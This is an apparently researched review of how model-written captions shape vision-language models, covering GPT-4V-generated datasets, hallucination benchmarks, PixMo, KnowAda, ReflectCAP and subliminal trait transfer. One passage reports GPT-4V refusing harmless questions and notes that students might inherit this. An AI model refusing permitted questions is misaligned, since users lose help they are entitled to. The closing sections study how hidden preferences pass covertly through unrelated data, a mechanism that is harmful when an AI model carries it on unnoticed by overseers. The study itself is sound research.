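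In *To See is to Believe*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4V both the images and the bounding boxes from LVIS, a dataset that labels COCO's pictures with many more categories. The resulting dataset, LVIS-Instruct4V, contains 110,000 conversations and 110,000 descriptions. They also print examples from LLaVA's data in which the text-only GPT-4 got details such as a colour or a location wrong. GPT-4V's answers were more detailed, with more words for position, number, size, colour, material and shape, but counting these words cannot establish whether the details were right.

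### What the new captions improved

Chen and colleagues first replaced 3.5% of LLaVA-1.5's tuning data, 23,000 detailed descriptions, with GPT-4V captions. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 gained 22 points on MME and 1.3 points on MMBench, a multiple-choice test. In the original LLaVA, the swap covered 14.5% of the data, and the model gained 223 points on MME and 2.7 on MMBench.

In a second, more tightly controlled experiment, the team pretrained the same model in the same way on the same 558,000 images, using either short captions from an older model, BLIP, or long ones from Share-Captioner. With the long captions, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 68.3% on MMBench and from 66.9% to 68.9% on SEED-Bench, another multiple-choice test. Only the captions differed, so they must have caused the gains, barring chance. But Share-Captioner's captions were about 15 times as long as BLIP's,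 so the gains may come from more detail, fewer errors or both.

Wang and colleagues replaced LLaVA-Instruct in LLaVA-1.5's tuning data with conversations written by GPT-4V. Their smaller model improved from 64.3% to 67.1% on MMBench and from 30.5 to 34.6 on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended answers. The larger model improved from 35.4 to 40.2 on MM-Vet. However, GPT-4 grades the answers on MM-Vet and may favour a model that writes like GPT-4V.

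On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, the swap slightly lowered scores, from 85.9 to 84.0 for the smaller model and from 85.9 to 85.3 for the larger one. Both models scored 86.0 when Wang and colleagues mixed the old and new data. One might have expected a clear improvement from the swap, because the text-only teacher could not check whether objects were present. Perhaps LLaVA-1.5 had already learned most of what POPE tests from other data. The swap also removed LLaVA's reasoning questions and detailed descriptions, so the teacher's access to images was not the only thing that changed.

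### What GPT-4V got wrong

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Analysis of Hallucination in GPT-4V(ision)*, built a benchmark called Bingo around 190 cases in which GPT-4V had failed, with 131 successes for comparison. People marked each answer right or wrong. Three parts of the benchmark test for biases:

- *Region.* 105 pictures show food, buildings, cartoons and other subjects from East Asia, South Asia, South America, Africa and the West. GPT-4V recognised Milan Cathedral, for example, but took Notre-Dame d'Afrique in Algiers for a basilica in France.
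- *Text in images.* Cui and colleagues translated the writing in pictures, such as comics, so that the same picture existed in English, French, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese.
- *Facts.* Some pictures contradict common knowledge, such as a diagram of the solar system without Saturn. GPT-4V described Saturn anyway.

They also ran the benchmark on LLaVA-1.5 and on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

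| Model | Western images | Other regions | English text | Other languages | Pictures that fit the facts | Pictures that contradict them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 95.2 | 22.6 | 85.0 | 28.3 | 90.6 | 9.4 |
| Bard | 85.7 | 34.5 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 75.0 | 18.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71.4 | 17.1 | 63.6 | 2.3 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4V's score for other regions is 26.8%.) Cui and colleagues attribute 93% of GPT-4V's errors on the contradictory pictures to its reliance on prior knowledge, which makes these errors a clear case of language bias.

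Cui and colleagues deliberately collected failures, so these percentages do not show how often GPT-4V fails in ordinary use. The gaps between columns are more informative, but they may be too large if the team looked harder for failures in some categories than in others. The samples are also small. If the five regions have equal shares, 95.2% means 20 of 21 Western images.

Anyone using GPT-4V to write training data would have struggled to remove such errors by prompting. Telling the model that its answer was wrong and asking it to try again reduced hallucinations by about 17%. Asking it to think step by step usually did not help. GPT-4V was also easy to mislead. It answered 96% of one set of questions correctly when the wording suggested the right answer and 12% when the wording suggested a wrong one.

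GPT-4V did much better on more ordinary questions. In *ALLaVA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it to write 1.3 million captions and answers, and checked a sample of 100 answers by hand. GPT-4V was right 78% of the time when it answered directly and 84% when it described the image first. The original human answers to the same questions were right 88% of the time. With only 100 questions, the gap between 84% and 88% could easily be chance, so GPT-4V may have been about as reliable as the people it replaced, though the two could still make different kinds of mistakes.

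### What passed into the datasets and the students

Models trained on GPT-4V's captions most clearly inherit its style. *VibeCheck* (2024) compared GPT-4V's captions for 1,000 COCO images with Gemini 1.5 Flash's. GPT-4V wrote more poetically, told a story about the scene and attributed emotions and personalities to the people in it. Ten such traits were enough to identify which model wrote a caption with 99% accuracy.

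Share-Captioner learned this style from GPT-4V's captions. Describing a boy at bat in a baseball game, GPT-4V wrote that the spectators' faces were too blurred to read, but also that their presence "adds a sense of anticipation and excitement to the scene". Share-Captioner, which was not trained on this image, used the same ten words about the spectators. It also described "the intensity in his eyes" and said that the spectators' attention was riveted on the play. Share-Captioner had therefore learned to report emotions even where GPT-4V had written that they could not be seen. This is only one image, but two models are unlikely to produce the same ten words independently.

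More recent models have recognisable styles too. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, trained a classifier to tell whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o had written a caption, and it was right 99.7% of the time. Its accuracy was still above 90% after another model had paraphrased the captions, and 93% when it was given only keywords. Each model's style therefore includes what its captions mention, and rewording them would not remove it.

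Developers of image generators also train on model-written captions, so Tao and colleagues checked whether the signature also appears in generated images. They gave the captions to image generators as prompts and trained a second classifier on the resulting images. It identified the captioning model at most 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Training a generator on each model's captions might leave a stronger trace, but they did not test this.

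Errors are harder to trace from GPT-4V to the models trained on its captions. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) had people check captions from several models sentence by sentence. They found mistakes in 26.6% of sentences from a ShareGPT4V captioner, compared with 8.2% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for GPT-5. The ShareGPT4V captioner wrote almost nine sentences per image, so its captions averaged more than two faulty sentences each. But Saito and colleagues did not test GPT-4V, and some of these mistakes may not come from its captions.

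In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BLIP on either COCO's human captions or ShareGPT4V captions of the same images, then measured errors in both the training captions and the models' output. By the CHAIR measure, 20.7% of the ShareGPT4V captions named an object that was not in the picture. The BLIP model trained on them made this mistake in 21.5% of its captions, compared with 4.7% for the model trained on human captions.

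Length explains part of this difference, since the model trained on ShareGPT4V wrote about 14 times as much. But the share of named objects that were absent also rose, from 3.1% to 6.9%. This is decent evidence that models trained on such captions inherit their tendency to name absent objects. It does not show that the tendency came from GPT-4V, which captioned only 50,000 COCO images for ShareGPT4V, so Share-Captioner may have written many of the captions used in the test.

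Hirota and colleagues also measured gender bias by comparing how well captions covered the same types of object in pictures of men and of women. On average, the gap was 7.0 points in COCO's captions and 24.9 points in ShareGPT4V's. The students trained on them had gaps of 7.8 and 30.5 points. On a second measure, of how much gender-stereotypical information captions contain, the ShareGPT4V student scored 14.3, which is better than the 17.4 of its training data. The paper concludes that students generally amplify the problems in their data. For ShareGPT4V, it seems fairer to say that the student inherited them, since hallucination barely changed and one gender measure worsened while the other improved.

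The biases that Bingo found in GPT-4V could also pass to models trained on its captions, but the evidence for this is weak. LLaVA-1.5 and Bard also did much worse on non-Western images than on Western ones, although LLaVA-1.5's image instructions came from text-only GPT-4 and older datasets, not from GPT-4V. A model trained on GPT-4V's captions that does badly on African landmarks may therefore have learned this from its own pretraining data. ShareGPT4V may even have prevented some of these errors, because its prompts gave GPT-4V the names of landmarks.

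A student trained on GPT-4V's refusals might also learn to decline harmless questions. *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (2023) found that the model refused to answer 4 of 20 questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday images. It also refused some questions about people's age, race or gender while answering similar ones. ALLaVA's prompt instructed GPT-4V to refuse requests for personal information or discriminatory judgements. But none of the audits above counted refusals in a training set or compared students trained with and without them.

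### PixMo: describing pictures aloud

In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) wanted to build a strong vision-language model, Molmo, without copying a proprietary one, so their PixMo data contain no outputs from outside vision-language models. The main part, PixMo-Cap, has detailed captions for 712,000 web images on about 70 topics, including street signs, memes, drawings and blurry photographs.

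People who type captions tend to mention only a few prominent things, because long paragraphs take time to write. They may also paste in a chatbot's answer. Deitke and colleagues instead asked annotators to talk about each image for at least 60 seconds, later raised to 90, with seven questions to guide them. Annotators gave far more detail in less time than by typing, and the recordings served as evidence that they had not used a model. The finished captions average 196 words, compared with 11 for COCO.

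PixMo's captions still relied heavily on language models, but these had no access to the images. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a text-only language model then removed the marks of speech and made the style more consistent. If several people had described the same image, the model merged their descriptions. The model could therefore introduce its own phrasing and perhaps its own errors, although it had far more information about each picture than GPT-4 had when it worked from COCO's captions.

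For another part of PixMo, annotators wrote questions about images. A text-reading program and a captioner trained on PixMo-Cap turned each image into text, and the language model used that text to write an answer. The annotator, who could see the image, either accepted the answer or explained what was wrong and asked for a revision. This produced 162,000 checked question-answer pairs. For another 214,000 pairs, the language model wrote both the question and the answer from the caption alone, much as GPT-4 had done for LLaVA. PixMo also includes 2.3 million examples in which people point to objects, and some of these teach the multimodal model to respond when the object is not in the image.

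Deitke and colleagues then changed Molmo's caption data while keeping the rest of the training the same. They scored each version on 11 benchmarks and on a measure they call caption F1. For this measure, up to six people described each of 1,500 new images aloud. GPT-4o then broke the model's captions into statements and compared them with what the people said. A caption scores well if it covers most of what people mentioned and does not contradict it.

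| Caption data | Images | Caption F1 | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | not reported | 74.9 |
| ShareGPT datasets (captions by GPT-4V and GPT-4o) | 158,000 | 36.3 | 74.9 |
| A quarter of PixMo-Cap | 178,000 | 51.6 | 76.3 |
| PixMo-Cap, edited captions only | 712,000 | 53.0 | 76.5 |
| PixMo-Cap, edited captions and raw transcripts | 712,000 | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| PixMo-Cap's images with captions by GPT-4o | 712,000 | 52.9 | 77.5 |

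Much of PixMo's advantage over ShareGPT4V probably comes from its choice of images rather than from its human captions. In the second and third rows, which use a similar number of images, PixMo's captions led to a caption F1 15 points higher, while the ShareGPT data raised the benchmark average no more than having no captions at all. But when GPT-4o described PixMo's own images, its captions gave almost the same F1 as the edited human ones and slightly better benchmark results. A better teacher model may also explain some of PixMo's advantage, since all the captions in the last row came from GPT-4o. Deitke and colleagues mention both explanations.

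People who compared the models' answers also saw little difference. In a 500-question test, annotators preferred the version trained on GPT-4o's captions to the standard Molmo 55% of the time, excluding ties. If a quarter of the comparisons were ties, the margin of error would be about five points, so this result is close to chance. The version trained without PixMo-Cap data won only 35% of its comparisons with the standard Molmo, so having detailed captions mattered much more than whether they came from people or GPT-4o.

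In a larger evaluation, about 870 people compared 27 models, and the biggest Molmo came second, just behind GPT-4o. Many of the questions involved counting or description, which are Molmo's strengths. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models on their own questions, the same model ranked below several proprietary models. Both results show that a model trained without a vision-language teacher can be competitive.

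### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

ShareGPT4V and PixMo differ in many ways besides who wrote the captions. Half of the images that GPT-4V described for ShareGPT4V come from COCO, while PixMo's images come from a much wider range of web pictures. The projects also asked for different information, edited the captions differently and used different training recipes.

To isolate the effect of who wrote the captions, a study would have people and GPT-4V describe the same images, guided by the same questions and at the same length. One language model would edit both sets of captions, because editing only the human captions would add the model's style to that set alone. The study would then train identical models on each set, ideally several times, and test them for invented objects, regional and language gaps, unnecessary refusals and style.

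No published study seems to do all of this. The GPT-4o version of Molmo comes closest, because it keeps the images and the student model fixed, but it uses a later teacher than GPT-4V. GPT-4o also judged caption F1 and may have favoured captions like its own, while the reference descriptions came from people speaking aloud, which favours PixMo. The two scores also don't show whether the versions make different mistakes, since a model that misreads Arabic signs could get the same average as one that miscounts chairs. Hirota and colleagues measured invented objects and gender gaps with the images held fixed, but their human captions were far shorter than the GPT-4V ones.

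Captions by a strong model seem to work about as well as captions by people for building a student model's overall ability. Whether the two kinds of captions give the student different biases is still an open question.

### Synthetic captions in 2025 and 2026

Developers now routinely train on captions written by models, as the Qwen team did for Qwen3-VL. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) identifies invented details as a major problem in an earlier dataset of web captions rewritten by a vision-language model, and offers a cleaner dataset for pretraining.

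*Mage-VL* (2026), a report on a model that handles streaming video, includes a detailed captioning prompt with examples of good and bad wording. The prompt requires every statement to be "visually verifiable from the image alone" and bans a long list of words, including "serene", "cozy", "atmosphere" and "sense of". Several of these are typical of GPT-4V's captions from 2023. Vision-language models evidently still tend to write this way, although the ban does not show whether they learned it from GPT-4V.

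The same prompt bans phrases such as "no people" and "no text". This keeps captions from listing things that are not in the image, but a later stage of training would then have to supply the negative examples that guard against a bias toward answering "yes".

Readers can't tell how many of a dataset's captions are wrong just from knowing which model wrote them. Developers can reduce the errors by having another model check the captions. Saito and colleagues took five million captions written by Qwen2 and kept about one million that Qwen3-VL scored highly. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the captions they kept. Given a COCO caption, CLIP then placed the right picture among its top five 58.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% after training on a million captions chosen at random.

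However, models are often bad at detecting errors in their own captions. Saito and colleagues measured how often a checker scored a correct sentence above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 50%. On captions by GPT-4o, GPT-4o was right 58% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 81%. But on its own captions, Gemini 3 Pro was right only 54% of the time. A developer who uses the same model to write and filter captions will therefore miss many of its mistakes, and the student will train on them.

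## Dense captions that describe more than the model can see

The cleaning methods described so far look for false statements in captions. But a true caption that names details the model cannot make out in the picture can still teach the model to make things up. The risk is greatest for small models that learn from very detailed captions, such as the spoken ones in PixMo.

### How a true caption rewards guessing

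*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph of a monorail in Las Vegas with a caption that mentions three limousines parked under the track. Suppose a small model's vision encoder reduces the limousines to a dark blur, so the model can detect vehicles but not count them. Suppose also that among training images that look like this to the model, 50% of the captions mention two limousines, 30% mention three and 20% mention four.

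As with the murky dog photograph, the model minimizes its loss by matching these frequencies, which gives an average loss of 1.03 on the number. If it gave half its probability to a vaguer word such as "some", which these captions never use, the loss would rise by $\log 2$, to 1.72. Training therefore pushes the model away from the vague word and towards a number. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, it will output "two" every time and be wrong about half of these pictures, even though every training caption was correct.

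Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this mechanism in text models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions and changed only the answers to questions that the original model found unfamiliar. When half of these answers were B and half were C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards the same split. In a trivia experiment, they labelled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know", and the model learned to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions. It did not learn to distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones when they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions. So a model's response when it lacks knowledge depends on the answers it was trained on for unfamiliar questions, and dense captions always give an answer.

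Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a similar explanation for images in *HallE-Control*. They looked at captions that GPT-4 had written from COCO's annotations and concluded that the objects in them were real, but that some were so small or hidden that even people struggled to find them. HalluciDoctor counted many invented objects in LLaVA's data, but some of these may have been tiny real objects that its detector missed.

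Zhai and colleagues then varied the resolution of the images given to a LLaVA model. At 112 pixels a side, 21.7% of the objects it named were not in the image. This fell to 19.3% at 224 pixels and 16.0% at 336, while the model still named about nine objects per caption. The explanation predicts this drop, but higher resolution would probably reduce these errors whatever captions a model had learned from.

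### KnowAda: removing what the student gets wrong

Yanuka and colleagues tried to fix the captions instead. Their method, KnowAda (for "knowledge adapted"), edits each caption to suit one particular student:

1. Gemini, Google's model, turns the caption into questions that it answers, such as how many limousines are under the track. A typical caption yields about 13.
2. The student looks at the image and answers each question ten times, with some randomness. Gemini marks the answers against the caption.
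3. The share of wrong answers is the question's difficulty. If this exceeds a threshold $T$, the detail counts as unknown to the student.
4. Gemini rewrites the caption, deleting or blurring the unknown details and leaving the rest alone.

In one example, the student identifies the monorail correctly six times out of ten and counts the limousines correctly four times out of ten, so the two details have difficulties of 0.4 and 0.6. With $T=0.5$, the monorail stays in the caption and "three limousines" becomes "vehicles". With $T=0.2$, the setting in most of the experiments, both details count as unknown. With $T=1$, the caption stays the same.

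The team fine-tuned three small models, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, on DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long human-written descriptions. KnowAda shortened these descriptions from 122 words to a little over 80. To score a fine-tuned model's captions, Gemini split them into short claims and checked whether the human description supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither. People also judged the claims for 20 images per model while looking at the images. In the table, "details covered" is the share of details in the human description that the model's caption conveyed.

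| Student | Training captions | False claims, by Gemini | False claims, by people | Details covered, by people | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | Original | 41.6% | 20.4% | 43.2% | 62 |
| PaliGemma | KnowAda | 38.3% | 18.3% | 38.9% | 65 |
| TinyLLaVA | Original | 53.0% | about 50% | 31.4% | 100 |
| TinyLLaVA | KnowAda | 42.6% | 34.5% | 22.5% | 53 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Original | 47.2% | 33.4% | 48.1% | 109 |
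| LLaVA-1.5 | KnowAda | 33.7% | 17.1% | 31.8% | 55 |

KnowAda halved LLaVA-1.5's share of false claims in the human ratings, but the model also conveyed a third fewer details. PaliGemma's improvement is too small to mean much, since people judged only about 175 claims per model. But with captions written by Gemini, TinyLLaVA's false claims fell from 52.1% to 34.0% and its coverage did not change. In a larger run with PaliGemma and about 100,000 images from another dataset, false claims fell from 44.1% to 35.0%, as judged by Gemini, and coverage stayed at about 38%.

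The result hardest to reconcile with KnowAda's premise comes from a control experiment that deleted caption details at random. In an evaluation using Gemini, LLaVA-1.5 made false claims 34.7% of the time when trained on these captions, compared with 33.7% for KnowAda captions and 47.2% for the originals. Coverage was slightly lower with random deletion, at 23.9% compared with 25.8% for KnowAda. LLaVA-1.5 fails about 6 of the 13 questions on a typical caption, so random deletion should leave roughly half of the unknown details in place. If those details caused most of the errors, random deletion should have reduced errors much less than KnowAda did, but it achieved more than 90% of the same reduction.

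Most of KnowAda's benefit in this test therefore seems to come from simpler captions rather than from choosing the right details to remove. Perhaps a student model mainly learns how much detail to give, and then gives that much whether or not it can see those details.

*Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) describes one way this could happen. A model ends a caption by producing an end marker. Wherever a training caption continues, the loss lowers the probability of that marker, even if the caption already covers everything the model can see. Yue and colleagues scored LLaVA's training examples by how strongly they would discourage stopping, and removed the highest-scoring 20%. Training on the rest reduced the share of captions that named an absent object from 35.4% to 27.0%, while removing a random 20% made no difference. But the share of objects present that the model mentioned also fell,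 from 64.8% to 58.9%, so this model too avoided errors partly by saying less.

### ReflectCAP: human captions against the model's own

In *ReflectCAP*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a case where a student learned to describe more without making more mistakes, so the harm from dense captions can't come only from making students say too much.

ReflectCAP is mainly a prompting method. A model describes 30 images, compares its captions with human ones and writes two short lists, one of things it tends to invent and one of things it tends to leave out. For each new image, it writes one caption with the first list in its prompt and another with the second. It then adds details from the second caption to the first, checking them against the image.

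Min and colleagues also fine-tuned InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 9,647 human-written DOCCI captions, and separately on ReflectCAP's captions for the same images. They tested the models on 400 other images. *Factuality* is the share of a caption's claims that are true, and *coverage* is the share of questions about the image that a language model can answer from the caption alone.

| Model | Training | Factuality | Coverage |
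|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | None | 64.1 | 54.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Human captions | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | ReflectCAP captions | 66.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Human captions | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ReflectCAP captions | 69.9 | 63.5 |

Training on the human captions lowered Qwen's factuality by 11 points and barely improved its coverage. Training on ReflectCAP's captions raised both scores for both models. This fits the idea that student models can learn to describe more without becoming less factual, as long as they can see the extra details.

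The damage also came quickly. Qwen's factuality was already down to 57.0 after one pass through the human captions. By contrast, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that a text model learned facts it did not know slowly, and that the harm came late. Trained only on such facts, the model answered 37.5% of test questions correctly at its best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, and 25.8% after 50. Stopping early avoided most of the harm there, but would not have helped Qwen.

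A likely reason is that the captioning models only had to learn how much detail to include, not memorize anything. Prompting can have the same effect without training. When Min and colleagues put three human captions in the prompt as examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's factuality fell from 68.3 to 49.9 and InternVL3.5-4B's from 64.1 to 49.4. Coverage also fell slightly.

Another possible explanation is that training on ReflectCAP's captions does little damage because they require little change in the student's wording and structure, whatever details they contain. ReflectCAP normally runs on the model it is meant to improve, so its captions are probably close to what the student would have written anyway. One could test this by having the student rephrase the human captions in its own style, with every detail intact, and then training it on the result. If factuality still fell, the details would be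 the likely cause.

### Are the errors real?

Much of the evidence that more detailed captions contain more hallucinations relies on the CHAIR metric. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO images, inspected the captions that CHAIR had marked as hallucinated, and found that over 55% of the marked errors were false positives.

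Some of CHAIR's false alarms came from crude word matching. It counted a passenger when the caption described a seat for passengers, an orange in "orange juice", and a car in a sentence about there being no cars. Other false alarms came from incomplete annotations, which often leave out objects such as a laptop's keyboard, a distant traffic light or the table under a meal. Long captions use more figures of speech and mention more small objects, so both problems affect them more.

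The correction could be large. In Yue and colleagues' tests, CHAIR flagged 15.4% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 named. If 55% of those flags were also wrong, the true rate would be about 7%. The same objection applies to Hirota and colleagues' comparison of students trained on ShareGPT4V and COCO captions, because it also used CHAIR on captions of very different lengths.

Feng and colleagues accept that earlier sentences in a model's caption can cause errors in later ones. They also found that models tend to mention smaller objects towards the end of a caption, where Yanuka and colleagues found the most contradictions. Late errors could therefore come from the length of the preceding text, the small size of the objects, or both.

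KnowAda's measure mostly avoids CHAIR's two problems. Gemini evaluates whole claims, so "no cars" should not count as a car, and a true detail missing from the human description should count as neutral rather than false. But an invented detail can count as neutral too. Gemini also seems to label too many claims false. It labeled 41.6% of PaliGemma's claims false, while people looking at the images labeled 20.4% false. The human ratings are the better evidence, and they still show large improvements for two of the three student models.

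For ReflectCAP, Min and colleagues used a measure from *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o checks each claim against both the image and a human caption, so the measure can give credit for a true detail that the human caption leaves out. It agreed with human judgements of which of two captions was more factual better than a measure that used only the image and one that used only the reference text.

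However, GPT-4o also misses visual details. When Lee and colleagues had it check accurate, human-written DOCCI captions, it scored their factuality at only 62.8. This is a particular problem for the ReflectCAP experiment, because a model fine-tuned on DOCCI captions may learn to mention the fine details that GPT-4o wrongly rejects. Some of Qwen's 11-point drop could therefore be GPT-4o's error, though a drop that large is unlikely to be all measurement error. Min and colleagues report no human ratings of the fine-tuned models, and even a small set would help.

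### The same caption for different students

Whether a caption is good training data therefore depends on which model will learn from it, as well as on whether it is true and supported by its image. When Yanuka and colleagues compared the questions that their three student models failed, only about half were the same for all three. Stronger models also handle human-level detail better. The three example captions that lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's factuality by 18 points lowered GPT-4.1-mini's by less than 2, and GPT-4.1-mini's coverage rose from 68.1 to 71.5.

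A developer who wants captions matched to what a model can see therefore has to test each new model separately, which adds to the cost. Keeping the original captions also makes sense, because details that mislead a small model may be useful to a later one.

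## What else a student learns from its teacher's outputs

Anyone who checks the training data closely enough can find a false object in a caption or a shortage of "no" answers. But a student can also acquire traits from its teacher that no reader would notice in the data. In *subliminal learning*, a teacher's trait, such as a preference for cats, passes to a student through data that do not mention the trait.

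Researchers first found this in language models. In a typical experiment, they give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction) saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. They then train a student, which is a copy of the original model without the system prompt, on the remaining replies, and it names cats as its favourite animal more often. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 such lists. When they updated all the weights, the student named cats only 3% of the time. When they used the smallest version of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, the student named cats 87% of the time.

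### How numbers can carry a preference

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, explain the effect with a first-order argument, which treats all changes to the model as small. Write $\theta_0$ for the parameters of the base model and $\theta_0+\varepsilon u$ for those of the teacher. Here $u$ is the direction, of length 1, in which training on the trait moved the teacher, and $\varepsilon$ is how far it moved. The student also starts at $\theta_0$. If a training step on the teacher's numbers changes the student's parameters by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

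$$\|\delta\|^2-2\varepsilon\,\delta^{\top}u$$

For small steps the second term dominates, so the student moves closer to the teacher whenever $\delta^{\top}u$ is positive.

A simple case shows why it should be positive. Suppose the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, and let the matrix $J$ give the change in the outputs on the number task for a small change in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon Ju$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is $\delta\approx\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}Ju$, which gives

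$$\delta^{\top}u\approx\eta\varepsilon\,\|Ju\|^2$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the change that created the trait had no first-order effect on the outputs for the number task.

Moving towards the teacher should usually strengthen the preference too, because $u$ is the direction that made the teacher prefer cats. But $\delta$ also has a part perpendicular to $u$, which could raise or lower the preference, so the argument predicts a tendency rather than a certain result for every trait. If the student starts from a different base than the teacher, the teacher is no longer a small step away and the calculation does not apply. Chauhan and Shah note in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* that earlier work proved transfer when the two share a starting point and the teacher's learning rate is small enough.

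*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) measured this alignment in a small network that learned to recognise digits by imitating auxiliary outputs of its teacher. On about 78% of steps, the direction that improved the imitation also improved digit recognition. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The student still reached 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing, which suggests that the effect of a slight alignment can add up over many steps.

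A system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so prompted teachers need a slightly different explanation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that such a prompt shifts a language model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and that training on numbers the teacher generated gives the student a similar shift. When they reset the student's activations along that direction to the base model's values, over half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared.

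### Counting shapes and choosing pandas

Hatami and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model can pass on a preference in this way. They fine-tuned a biased teacher on 2,000 pairs of animal photographs with questions such as "Which image would you keep?", always labelling the target animal as the right choice. They fine-tuned a control teacher on the same pairs, but labelled the target as the right choice only half the time.

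Hatami and colleagues then showed both teachers pictures of one to eight coloured shapes and asked them to count the shapes and write eight two-digit numbers from a range that depended on the count. For four shapes, the range was 25 to 49. In one example, the biased teacher wrote 34 38 40 42 44 47 49 32 and the control teacher wrote 34 48 25 42 27 33 45 32. The researchers kept a picture only if both teachers had counted correctly and followed the rules, and selected 8,000 pictures. They trained one student on each teacher's numbers, using the same pictures and questions for both. Both students started from the same base model as the teachers.

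The students then chose among photographs of six animals, 1,200 times each. The largest effect was for pandas in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the biased teacher's student chose the panda 40.4% of the time and the control student 30.5%. Students could still identify the animals almost perfectly when asked by name, so the training had changed their choices without affecting their ability to recognise a panda.

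This was the largest of 48 results, which covered six animals, four models and two ways of generating the numbers. The panda effect came from numbers that the teacher generated by always choosing its most probable token. When the teacher sampled tokens at random, the effect fell to 1.6 points. In the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the biggest effect was 6.0 points, for dolphins. All of these effects are small compared with the preferences of the teachers that Hatami and colleagues report in detail, which chose their target at least 98% of the time.

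Effects of two or three points may just be variation between training runs, which the confidence intervals may not capture because they come from resampling the test results. When Hatami and colleagues trained only the first layer of the language model, the biased teacher's student chose pandas 2.6 points *less* often than the control student, and the interval again excluded zero. The same doubt applies to the results for faces. For five attributes, including beards and headwear, the effects in Qwen2-VL-2B ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 points, and most of the intervals included zero.

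The panda effect grew from 3.2 points with 512 examples to 9.9 with 8,000, as one would expect if small aligned steps add up. But the larger datasets also meant more training steps, and more data did not strengthen the effect for some other animals and models.

The panda student also learned some of its teacher's wording, even though it had seen only the teacher's numbers, not its explanations. When the biased teacher and both students chose the same picture and explained why, the panda student's explanations shared more words with the teacher's than the control student's did (an overlap score of 14.5 against 8.8, after removing the animals' names).

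### From lists of numbers to pictures

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used training data without images. They used a system prompt to tell Qwen3-VL-8B, the teacher, that it loved one of 35 things, including animals, colours, patterns, art styles and everyday objects. For each one, they trained a student from the same base model on 100,000 lists of numbers that the teacher generated. They changed only the language model, but it also processes the vectors from the vision encoder.

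To measure the effect on images, they first took the difference $d_t$ between the base model's average representation of pictures of trait $t$ and of comparable pictures of other things. They then compared the average representation of 160 unrelated images in the student, $\bar h_S$, with that in the base model, $\bar h_0$:

$$\Delta_t=\frac{(\bar h_S-\bar h_0)^{\top}d_t}{\|d_t\|^2}$$

The shift in the unrelated images is measured as a percentage of the distance between pictures of the trait and the other pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the images moved towards the trait. The average shift was 5.4% for animals and colours, 24% for patterns, 9% for art styles and 2.4% for objects. Students of a teacher without a trait showed almost no shift, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the effect. All 18 students based on a different model, Molmo2, also shifted towards their trait.

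The shift affected how students interpreted ambiguous pictures. In one test, a photograph of one animal faded into another. Across this and similar tests, 26 of 30 students named their own animal or colour earlier than students with other traits did. Prior expectations influenced the answer, as they did with the murky dog photograph, but here they came from lists of numbers.

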